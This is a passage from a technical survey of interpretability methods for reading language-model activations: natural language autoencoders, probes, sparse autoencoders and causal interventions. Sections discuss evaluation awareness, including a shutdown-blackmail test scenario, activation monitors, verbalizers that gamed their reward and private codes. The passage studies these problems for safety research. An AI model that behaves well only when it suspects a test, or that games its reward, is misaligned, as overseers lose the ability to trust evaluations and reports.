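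In a July 2026 audit, *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto looked for both problems, first in a published autoencoder for Qwen2.5 7B. Dingeto replaced one specific claim at a time with a false one and counted the original claim as grounded if the reconstruction got clearly worse. The unaltered descriptions scored 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. Paraphrasing the descriptions left the score high, but masking their content words made it collapse, so the score seems to depend on the gist of the description.

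The 2% is a lower bound, since the method also misses claims that do reflect the activation. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, the method detected that topic only 28% of the time. The other 98% of the claims aren't necessarily false, but the reconstruction score is almost useless for judging whether any one claim is true. Probes recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as well as they recovered the gist, so many of the details in the descriptions were probably absent from the activations.

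To find private codes, Dingeto trained small autoencoders on artificial stories and marketplace descriptions made by filling the gaps in a template, so the correct value for each gap was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on false statements. For the affected gaps, the share of grounded statements exceeded the share of true ones by 0.30 to 0.80. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately. True statements remained grounded, but grounding of the coded statements fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, as expected if only the original reconstructor could decode them.

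It isn't clear how far this applies to the autoencoders for Claude. True claims in their descriptions mattered more to the reconstruction than false ones, which is evidence against a code on this scale. But false claims related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones. Naming the wrong Korean chronicle, for example, can help the reconstructor because it still conveys that the text is about Korean history, so the reward can encourage false details even without a code. Testing the descriptions with an independently trained reconstructor would help to distinguish a code from false details that convey the topic.

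### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto first tried to fix the verbalizer by rewarding it for grounded claims. The reward rose, but an independent audit found no improvement. The verbalizer had restructured its sentences, which changed how the measure counted them.

The approach that worked, called RECAP, changes the model under study. During training, small linear classifiers try to predict chosen facts from the model's activations, and the model trains to help them:

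$$\text{total loss} = L_{\text{text}} + w\,L_{\text{facts}}.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting text, the second is the classifiers' error on the chosen facts, which Dingeto calls "designated" content, and $w$ sets the balance between them. Training adjusts the model and the classifiers together to reduce the total. All the tests used new probes, in case the model had learned to encode the facts in a way that only the original classifiers could decode.

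On the artificial texts, new probes recovered the designated content perfectly, and new verbalizers stated it correctly almost every time, with no codes. The model's prediction loss rose by only 0.001 nats.

Dingeto then continued training Pythia-160M, a small but real language model. Each designated fact was whether a particular word had occurred in the recent text. With 64 such words, the prediction loss rose by 0.010 nats, which was indistinguishable from zero. With 512, it rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats. Most of the results in the table are AUC scores. AUC is the probability that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

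| Test on Pythia-160M | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| New probe detects the designated words (AUC) | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Share of words stated by the verbalizer that are true | 0.06 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Probe ranks the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones (AUC) | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| The same after deliberate falsification (AUC) | 0.51 | 0.95 |

For the last row, Dingeto replaced a true word in a description with a false one, choosing the replacement that gave the best reconstruction score. This removed about 87% of the score's usual penalty for a false word. The probe on the RECAP model still detected the false words, because editing the description doesn't change the activation.

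The verbalizer improved too, but it remained less reliable than the probe. More than half of the words it produced were false, and the reconstruction still depended on many of those false words. Dingeto therefore recommends taking claims from the verbalizer and checking them with the probe. That is sensible, but it limits the checks to facts that someone chose before training, and the main attraction of natural language autoencoders is that they can reveal something nobody thought to look for. On words outside the chosen set, the RECAP probe did no better than the ordinary one (0.66 against 0.70).

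The benefit also disappears within a few hundred steps of further training unless the classifiers stay in place. RECAP guarantees only that the information is stored, not that the model uses it. Changing the designated content in the activation barely affected the model's behaviour, so the method may partly create information for the probe to find.

### Does the model suspect a test?

RECAP requires correct labels, but some of the most important concepts have none. One example is whether a model suspects that it is being tested. If a model behaved well only when it suspected a test, safety evaluations would be misleading, and the model might not mention its suspicion. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one run it declined and never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this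 feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Nobody can check this sentence against what the model suspected, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether such descriptions become more or less common when they should. For each transcript, they took the descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's responses and had a language model look for signs that the model recognized it was being tested. They flagged the transcript if there was at least one sign. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them.

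Anthropic first compared evaluations with real use. The flagged share was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic reports 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding. The share was below 1% for conversations from ordinary users. Two of 50 internal coding sessions (4%) were flagged, but both were about designing evaluations.

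They then had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more natural, for instance by turning an exam question about a chemical into a request from someone in a laboratory. The flagged share fell or stayed the same for every evaluation, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

A verbalizer that recovered only the gist of the text could produce both results. SWE-bench problems have a recognizable format, and some descriptions mentioned the benchmark by name. The verbalizer could identify the kind of text from the activation and then add "this is an evaluation" itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this is less likely than when one asks the model a question, because the verbalizer receives only one activation, not the whole conversation. One could test the gist explanation by giving a language model a short summary of each text and measuring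 how often it describes the text as a possible evaluation.

In the remaining experiment, the researchers subtracted the activations for a neutral prompt from those for a prompt that announced a test, and used the difference as a direction for "being tested". Adding this direction while the model worked on six evaluations increased the flagged share in all of them, and subtracting it reduced the share, even on evaluations where the model never mentioned a test. The decrease suggests that the original descriptions depended on something in the activations along that direction. It is more informative than the increase, since a verbalizer should be able to detect a direction that someone has just added. However, the intervention could also have changed the responses, and therefore the gist.

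These results support using the measure to compare evaluations, but not reading 26% as the share of problems on which Claude believed it was being tested. That figure depends on the arbitrary choice to sample 50 tokens and require only a single sign of suspicion. On the blackmail test, the measure detected suspicion less often than the model openly stated it, apparently because the random tokens rarely fell near the relevant passage.

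### Use in monitoring

Applying the method to every token would avoid that problem but take too much compute. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover a whole transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

Demand for such tools is growing anyway, because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand networks completely towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the text may miss more. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate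 and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

As of May 2026, Anthropic had used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release, but considered the method impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. Even in audits, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes rather than single claims, and they try to confirm a finding with other methods before fully trusting it. They plan to check in future audits whether a model suspects it is being tested without saying so.

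## How well do decoders work in trained networks where the answer is known?

Decoders can be tested on a network trained on a narrow task. Its activations come from ordinary training, unlike synthetic vectors. An outside program can also calculate some of the facts the network needs for its task, whereas nobody knows what a network computes on ordinary text.

### Reading a board from a list of moves

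The best-studied example is the small Othello model mentioned earlier. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained it on lists of moves, without showing it a board or any rules. In Othello, a player must place each disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the discs already on the board, and there are far too many possible games to memorize. A model that almost always predicts legal moves probably keeps track of the discs.

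Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used this model and a similar one trained on 16 million human chess games. The chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. For each model, they trained over 500 sparse autoencoders on the activations after the sixth layer and compared the latents with facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3".

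They used two scores. Coverage measures how well single latents match single facts. For each fact $g$ in a list $G$, it takes the F1 score of the latent $i$ that detects the fact best, and then averages over the list:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\max_i F_1(i, g).$$

Board reconstruction uses all the latents together. The researchers labelled each latent with every fact that was true at least 95% of the time when the latent was active. On new games, they filled in the board from the labels of the active latents and calculated the F1 score of the result. These are the best scores for the positions of the pieces:

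| Decoder | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders reconstruct the board well, even though few latents match a single fact about it. Many latents detect combinations of facts, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Suppose ten latents each detect a different tenth of the positions with a knight on f3. Each is active only when a knight is there, but used alone as a knight detector it would miss 90% of the knights, giving an F1 score of only 0.18. Together the ten would find every knight, so the full set of latents can still be used to read the board.

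As on the synthetic data, the autoencoders miss information that linear probes can find. For chess, the gap may be larger than the table shows, because another table in the paper lists the best autoencoder scores as 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction.

For Othello, the gap in coverage is probably smaller than it looks. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the evaluation code divides by 192 facts but scores only 128 of them, because it ignores empty squares, so coverage cannot exceed 0.667. If the published 0.52 comes from the same calculation, the latents' average over the 128 scored facts is about 0.78.

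### Facts that are easy to guess

The random network's low scores suggest that the autoencoders depend on what the chess and Othello models learned. But this holds only if the list of facts is well chosen. Karvonen and colleagues left out chess pieces that were still on their starting squares, because one can guess these from how far the game has gone. Including them raised the reconstruction score of an autoencoder on the first layer, which contains very little information about the board, from 0.01 to 0.52.

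Some of the paper's other chess facts have this problem. The table compares the F1 scores of a linear probe and the best single latent, both in the trained network and in one with random weights.

| Fact about the player to move | Linear probe, trained | Best latent, trained | Best latent, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Could give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
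| Has a fork (attacks two major pieces at once) | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

The first row is a clear success. The score of 0.96 for the queen is nearly as high, but a latent in a random network does almost as well. If a fact is true in a share $p$ of positions, a latent that is always active, and so carries no information about the board, has an F1 score of $2p/(1+p)$. At 90%, that is 0.95. Such a latent would also match the score of 0.54 for "could give check" if that fact is true in 37% of positions.

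We can know which positions contain a fork without knowing whether the model represents forks. The low score might mean that the autoencoder failed, that the model represents forks in a way no single direction captures, or that it doesn't represent them. Even the linear probe reaches only 0.68. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the representation isn't linear, and say that further experiments are needed to find out whether the model has one at all.

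Still, the board scores show differences that the usual measures don't. Autoencoders with 8,192 latents did no better than those with 4,096 on measures of sparsity and of how well the model works with reconstructed activations, but they recovered more of the board. The scores were also higher for autoencoders trained with p-annealing, a new method that replaces the L1 penalty with $\sum_i z_i^p$ and gradually lowers $p$ from 1 to 0.2. As $p$ falls, the penalty gets closer to a count of the active latents. A latent with a value of 4 adds 4 to the penalty at the start of training but only 1.3 at the end, so there is less pressure to shrink it.

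### Roles, fillers and illegal moves

The Othello board also offers a test of the tensor products that Smolensky proposed for binding. Cao and colleagues trained a probe that treats each square as a role and its content (empty, mine or theirs) as a filler. Its score for content $c$ on square $s$ is

$$r_s^\top M(h)\,f_c,$$

where $r_s$ has 52 numbers, $f_c$ has two, and $M(h)$ is a table computed linearly from the activation. The probe must use the same three filler vectors on all 64 squares. On held-out games it was 99.2% accurate, against 99.4% for an ordinary linear probe with nearly twice as many parameters. The model therefore seems to encode "mine" and "theirs" in much the same way across the board. The probe saw every square with every content during training, however, so this doesn't test whether the rule extends to new combinations.

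Cao and colleagues also compared eight types of autoencoder, each with about 180 to 260 active latents. Their reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94, so the type of autoencoder greatly affects reconstruction even when sparsity is similar.

Their main question was whether one can detect an illegal move from the activations. With labels, a linear probe separated legal from illegal moves with an AUC of 0.94. Without labels, they measured how far the activation shifts from one turn to the next and compared this distance with legal games at the same stage. The distance tends to be smaller than usual around an illegal move. This method gave an AUC of 0.68 on the raw activations and about 0.75 on the latents of the best autoencoder.

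This is one of the few tests in which an autoencoder improves on raw activations without labels. But the gain is modest, and Cao and colleagues chose the best of eight autoencoders using the same 500 games on which they report results. With raw activations, the detector raised false alarms on 37% of legal moves at the threshold they chose. The network was trained only on legal games, so the detector may respond to unfamiliar input in general rather than to a broken rule.

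It is unclear how far results from board games apply to language. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that far more features are active at once in an Othello model than in language models, especially in the middle layers. An autoencoder that relies on sparsity may therefore do worse on Othello than on text. In other ways Othello is easier, since the board has only 64 squares and everyone agrees on what to look for.

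### Networks built from a program

Researchers don't know in advance how a trained network will store the board. The compiler Tracr avoids this problem by translating a short program, such as one that sorts or counts tokens, directly into the weights of a transformer. Each variable in the program gets its own part of the residual stream, so researchers know what the network stores and where.

The resulting network is too simple to stand in for a language model. Its variables don't overlap unless someone compresses the network afterwards, so a decoder doesn't have to deal with interference. It also doesn't contain thousands of other features that a decoder could mistake for the right one. A decoder that fails on such a network is unlikely to work on a language model, but success is weak evidence that it will.

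InterpBench is a collection of small transformers trained by gradient descent with an objective that pushes them to follow a known circuit. Their weights look more like those of normal networks, but each model still performs one simple task, using variables that people chose.

### The war that began in 1711

Researchers can also test decoders on a real language model, using a task whose mechanism is already known. When GPT-2 Small reads "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", it should continue with a number above 11. The earlier study of this task, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, identified neurons that lower the logits of years before the starting year and raise those of later ones.

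Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested whether a newer tool, the cross-layer transcoder, would find the same mechanism. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the outputs of the MLP blocks from their inputs, and each of its features can write to its own layer and all later ones. Goodfire trained one with 589,824 features and traced which of them contributed most to the prediction after "1711 to 17".

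The tool found relevant features. The feature with the largest effect on the answer "18" was most active just before later dates in texts that contained many years, including a date in Roman numerals. This feature raised the logits of years above 12 and lowered those of earlier years, as it should for a war that began in 1711.

But when Goodfire changed the starting year, this feature kept promoting the same years. After 1790 it still promoted 62, which is too early for the war to end. The known neurons adjust to the starting year. Another feature did depend on the starting year, but it was active only for starting years from 6 to 14, where it promoted numbers between about 10 and 30.

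This is probably partly because the features were chosen with a single prompt. Other starting years may have their own narrow features, which together produce the same comparison as the neurons. In that case, the tool's description of the mechanism is correct but divides it into different parts. However, someone who examined only the 1711 prompt would have wrongly described the strongest feature as a comparison with the starting year.

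### Who gets the book?

In the indirect object identification task, a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Researchers know roughly how GPT-2 Small does this. Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others pass on that name and its position, and a last group copies the other name.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used it to find out how good a dictionary could be if its makers knew which concepts mattered. They described each prompt by the indirect object ("Mary"), the subject ("John") and which name comes first. For each value $v$ of these attributes, such as "the indirect object is Mary", they computed a direction by averaging:

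$$u_v = (\text{average activation over prompts with } v) - (\text{average over all prompts}).$$

Changing "Mary" to "Anna" in an activation means subtracting Mary's direction and adding Anna's. To judge these edits, the researchers compared them with copying in the activations from a prompt that contained "Anna". The supervised edits led to the same next word as the copied activations more than 80% of the time.

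The autoencoders got some help in this test. For every prompt, an algorithm that had access to the target activation chose which latents to remove and which to add. Even so, they fell well short:

| Dictionary | Changes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | One direction removed, one added | Over 80% agreement with the true replacement |
| Autoencoder trained on prompts for this task | Up to 6 latents | Changes the order of the names, but the indirect object only to a small extent |
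| Autoencoder trained on general web text | Often 32 or more latents | Noticeable control, but sometimes by replacing almost the whole reconstruction |

The autoencoders trained on web text did about as well as task-trained ones whose dictionaries had stayed at their random starting values. This is a worrying comparison, because most published autoencoders are trained on general text. Makelov and colleagues had not tuned theirs thoroughly, however, and the gap later shrank. In a follow-up post from June 2024, *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task*, a wider search found task-trained autoencoders that came close to the supervised directions for editing. The 2025 version of *Towards Principled Evaluations* describes newer types, including TopK and Gated autoencoders, as "competitive with supervised features". (A Gated autoencoder decides separately whether a latent is active and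 how strongly.)

So the poor result in 2024 was partly due to the particular autoencoders used. But the follow-up succeeded by training on the task itself, which requires already knowing which task to study.

Makelov and colleagues also found a fault that the usual measures would not reveal. A strong concept can keep an autoencoder from fully learning a slightly weaker one that is just as important to the model's computation. In one attention head, the activations contained both the subject's name and the indirect object's, and the model used both. The autoencoders learned many latents for indirect objects but few for subjects, whose directions were slightly shorter. When the researchers artificially weakened the indirect objects in the activations, the autoencoders learned more latents for subjects.

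The other fault was that the autoencoders often split the order of the names, which has only two possible values, among ten or more latents with no clear meaning. More data may not fix this. In a toy model with two clusters of activations and unlimited data, a large autoencoder with suitable random directions had a lower training loss than the ideal one, which has a latent for each cluster.

### Plain probes on 113 datasets

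For most concepts in ordinary text, researchers have labels but don't know the mechanism. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that if latents correspond to concepts, they should at least make it easier to train a classifier. Their 113 datasets include labels for whether a headline was on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether an athlete plays basketball.

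They ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B and took the activation at the last token. The autoencoder probes used sparse probing, which here meant training a classifier on only 16 or 128 selected latents. The competing methods, including ordinary logistic regression and small neural networks, used the activation directly.

When many methods are tested, one of them is likely to do best by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore picked the method that did best on validation data for each dataset, then tested it on new data. They did this with and without autoencoder probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including these probes slightly lowered average performance.

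The researchers expected latents to be more useful when data were poor, because a few meaningful inputs leave less room for overfitting. They reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. None of this gave the autoencoder probes an advantage on average. (With flipped labels, validation data are unreliable too, so there they compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression.)

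On eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, the autoencoder probes often did worse. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", the best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French sentences. The latent was not active at all on the French phrase, which a label such as "mentions of living rooms" would not have indicated.

An earlier study by Anthropic researchers reported a small advantage for latents, which Kantamneni and colleagues suspect came from a weak baseline. The study took each latent's highest value anywhere in the text and, for the baseline, the highest value of each number in the raw activation. Taking the maximum makes sense for latents but not for raw activations, whose individual numbers have no particular meaning. The table shows how much the choice of baseline matters.

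| Autoencoder probe | Compared with | Datasets on which the autoencoder probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Probes on the last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value over all tokens | Probes on the last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of last-token probes and probes that learn which tokens to weight | 8.7% |

These results remove one of the more practical reasons for using an autoencoder. Newer types were not clearly better, since a slight upward trend across eight types was not statistically significant. But the results don't show that the latents fail to match the model's concepts. As Kantamneni and colleagues point out, even the model's true features might improve on ordinary probes only slightly. A linear probe can already find any direction if it has enough examples.

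### Concepts nobody listed

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in 2025, when it tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Ordinary linear probes worked very well, even on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. Probes on a small number of sparse autoencoder latents generalized less well. The team cited these results as a reason to move effort away from sparse autoencoders.

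Defenders of autoencoders replied that this is the wrong test, because autoencoders are supposed to find concepts that nobody thought to list. Someone who already knows which concept to look for and has labelled examples would naturally use a supervised probe. This is a fair objection to comparisons of accuracy, and it also applies to the board games, where researchers wrote the list of facts in advance. But the failures still matter, because an autoencoder that misses forks or the French for "living room" can miss an unknown concept in the same way, and researchers would have no list to check it against.

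Kantamneni and colleagues report two discoveries of the kind the defenders have in mind. One came from a dataset of human-written and AI-written texts, where the latent that best separated the two was active mainly on punctuation. This led the researchers to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. A classifier could therefore score well by using the last character, without detecting anything else about the writing.

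The other discovery came from a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text but didn't match many of the labels, and the sentences where it differed often did look ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from the labels on 25% of a sample of 1,000 sentences. On those sentences, the latent matched the vote much more often than logistic regression did.

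That last comparison favors any classifier that follows the labels less closely, because with only two possible answers, agreeing with the vote on these sentences means disagreeing with the label. Over all the sentences, the latent and logistic regression were about equally accurate.

In both cases, the researchers later found the same problem using an ordinary probe. For the punctuation, they ran the probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text and looked at where it responded most strongly. By then they knew what to look for, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have thought to check the last character of each text if the latent had not led them to it.

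## Does the model use the concepts that a decoder finds?

A decoder can correctly read a concept from an activation even when removing that concept would not change the model's output. Suppose a toy model names a country's currency, and its activation has three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. Both $x$ and $z$ are 1 in texts about Mexico and −1 in texts about Denmark, while $y$ is 0 in all ordinary text. The later layers compute the lead of "peso" over "krone" as $3y + z$.

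A probe trained on $x$ alone always identifies the country. But no later component reads $x$, so changing it does not affect the output. The table shows the effect of changing the activation for a text about Denmark.

| Change | Activation | Lead of "peso" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 | krone |
| Remove $x$ | (0, 0, −1) | −1 | krone |
| Swap in $x$ from Mexico | (1, 0, −1) | −1 | krone |
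| Remove $z$ | (−1, 0, 0) | 0 | tie |
| Swap in $z$ from Mexico | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 | peso |
| Add 1 to $y$ | (−1, 1, −1) | 2 | peso |

### Removing, adding and swapping

In a real model, the concept lies along some direction $v$, which we can take to have length 1. To remove it, one measures how far the activation extends along $v$ and subtracts that part:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v.$$

The remaining layers then run on $h'$ as usual. A reading of exactly zero may be unusual, so researchers often substitute the average reading.

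Steering adds the direction at a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The edited description that turned "rabbit" into "mouse" in Claude's couplet worked this way.

Swapping needs two prompts. One runs the model on a text about Mexico and saves the activation $h_M$. Then one runs it on a text about Denmark, stops at the same layer, and replaces only the reading along $v$:

$$h' = h_D + (h_M \cdot v - h_D \cdot v)\,v.$$

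Researchers also call this activation patching or an interchange intervention. Its advantage is that the new reading comes from running the model on a real text.

| Intervention | If the answer changes as predicted | If it doesn't change |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The answer depends on something along this direction | The model may not use the concept, or may have another copy of it |
| Steering | Later layers can respond to this direction | Nothing may read the direction, or the push may be too weak |
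| Swap | The difference between the prompts along this direction is enough to change the answer | The model may not use the concept, or other copies may outweigh the new value |

Successful steering is the weakest evidence that the model uses a concept. In the toy model, adding to $y$ changes the answer, even though $y$ is the same in every ordinary text. All of these results hold only for the prompts tested.

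### Changing a city's country but not its language

A good intervention should change one concept and leave related ones alone. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a table of facts about entities, including 3,552 cities. For example, replacing the "country" part of the activation for Paris with Tokyo's should make the model place Paris in Japan, but the model should still answer that people in Paris speak French and that the city is in Europe.

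The cause score is the share of questions about the chosen attribute whose answer changes to the other city's value. The isolation score is the share of questions about other attributes whose answer stays the same. The overall score is the average of the two. Huang and colleagues ran the swaps on Llama 2 7B at the last token of the entity's name and reported each method's best layer.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
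|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Directions of greatest variation | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask over single numbers | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| The same, also trained for isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Leaving the model unchanged would give a cause score near 0 and an isolation score near 100, for an average of about 50. The autoencoder therefore did no better than this baseline, though it was a small autoencoder that Huang and colleagues trained themselves.

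Distributed alignment search starts with random directions and adjusts them until swapping along them produces the desired answers. This training gives it an advantage on the test, which uses the same kind of swap. But the swap can also change other attributes. When it changed a city's continent, the time zone changed too in 62% of cases. Also training the method to leave other attributes unchanged largely fixed this.

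With all five methods trained with labels, country remained hard to separate from language, and latitude from longitude. This suggests that the cause lies in the model. If Llama computes a city's language from its country, then changing the country should change the language, and a low isolation score would accurately describe the model.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes part of this test in a broader benchmark, with newer models and published autoencoders. One of its two tracks measures how well a method locates a given variable. The score is the percentage of swaps after which the model gives the answer that a simple causal model of the task predicts. These are the best-layer results for cities on Llama 3.1 8B, where changing nothing would again score about 50. The last row comes from a later competition on the same benchmark.

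| What is swapped | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Selected autoencoder latents | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Selected single numbers | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| The same with a simple non-linear step | 89 | 79 | 79 |

The comparison between latents and single numbers from the raw activation is fair, since the same training procedure selected both. On Gemma 2 2B, their scores were within a point of each other for continent and language, and single numbers scored nine points higher for country. So the autoencoders gave no advantage over the raw activation, even though its individual numbers supposedly have no meaning.

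A failure can also mean that the model doesn't represent the variable. Mueller and colleagues looked for the carried digit in two-digit addition. If a model uses the carry, replacing its value in 17 + 25 with the value from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the answer from 42 to 32. No method did better than chance on Gemma, and the best reached 65% on Llama. The models may add without carrying, or may represent the carry in a form that these methods can't detect.

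*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the improvement in the last row. Only one team entered this track, with two non-linear extensions of distributed alignment search. Arad and colleagues warn that such a method may learn the variable instead of finding it in the model, which is the same problem as a probe memorizing its labels.

Two results make this less likely. The team's more flexible method did no better on cities than its simpler one. The simpler method also brought no improvement on the carry, though a method that could invent variables should have improved results there too. Running both methods on a network with random weights would test this more directly.

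### Steering towards 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detection and steering on the same 500 concepts, taken from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept. Some of the test texts used a related word in a different sense, to make detection harder.

In the steering test, instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models answered ordinary requests while the concept's direction was added to their residual streams. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. The table gives averages over two layers in each of two models.

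| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
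| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

The difference of means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. This simple calculation beat the autoencoders at both tasks. Prompting was by far the best way to steer, but since Gemma was trained to follow instructions, that result is little help in judging whether a direction is the one the model uses.

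The probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering. A probe is trained to separate two sets of texts, so its direction may also subtract other features that would interfere with the reading. Adding that direction to an activation would then change those features too. Similarly, choosing latents with labelled examples greatly improved detection but not steering.

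The detection scores also show less about the model than they seem to. Word counts, which use no activations at all, reached 0.914.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels partly explain the autoencoders' results. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried to fix this by labeling latents with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They measured how active each latent was across a post, matched latents to the tags they predicted best, and kept the 50 best matches that passed their filters. Then they held each latent at a high value while Gemma 2 9B answered requests. For several forums, steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, but prompting was still better.

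The LoRA score isn't directly comparable because it comes from AxBench's concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, so they were probably easier. But steering was rated nearly as high as prompting for including the concept, which suggests that the labels were accurate. One of the filters estimated each latent's effect on the output, and removing that filter made only a modest difference. So when the labels are good, the texts that activate a latent can be a reasonable guide to the effect of increasing its activation.

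### A swap that works through an unused pathway

Even a successful swap can mislead. In the toy model, suppose someone swaps along an equal mixture of $x$ and $y$, the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The reading is $1/\sqrt{2}$ for Mexico and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ for Denmark, so the swap adds

$$\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1, 0).$$

The activation for Denmark changes from (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1). The lead of "peso" is now 3 − 1 = 2, so the answer changes to "peso", even though the model doesn't keep the country along $v$. The prompts differ along $v$ because of $x$, which no later part of the model uses. The change along $v$ affects the output only through $y$, which is normally always 0.

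In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) called this an interpretability illusion and found it in practice. They used distributed alignment search on the task with Mary, John and the book, and found a direction in an MLP block that seemed to encode the position of the names. But earlier work had concluded that this block hardly contributes to the task.

The neurons of MLP blocks are especially prone to this. A block usually has four neurons per dimension of the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the space of neuron activations can't affect the block's output. Makelov and colleagues argue that swaps in the residual stream are safer. They also suggest that dormant pathways explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

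In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under this definition, so a test based on it could reject good explanations. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The toy model shows why the dispute is hard to settle, because it has a second, mathematically equivalent description that uses $v$ and the direction $u = (1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. In this description, both directions carry the country and later layers read both, but their effects on the output always cancel. Makelov and colleagues recognize this, but find it implausible that so many MLP blocks would contain pairs of directions that cancel perfectly.

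A practical check is to swap $x$ and $y$ together. This gives (1, 0, −1), and the answer stays "krone". If swapping one direction has a much larger effect than swapping the whole component that contains it, the direction is suspect.

The illusion is one example of a wider problem, since any intervention can create activations that never occur on ordinary text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathways" for parts of a network that are normally inactive in a given context but affect behaviour after an intervention. The paper also covers harmless cases. For example, (1, 0, −1) never occurs naturally in the toy model either, but this doesn't matter because nothing reads $x$.

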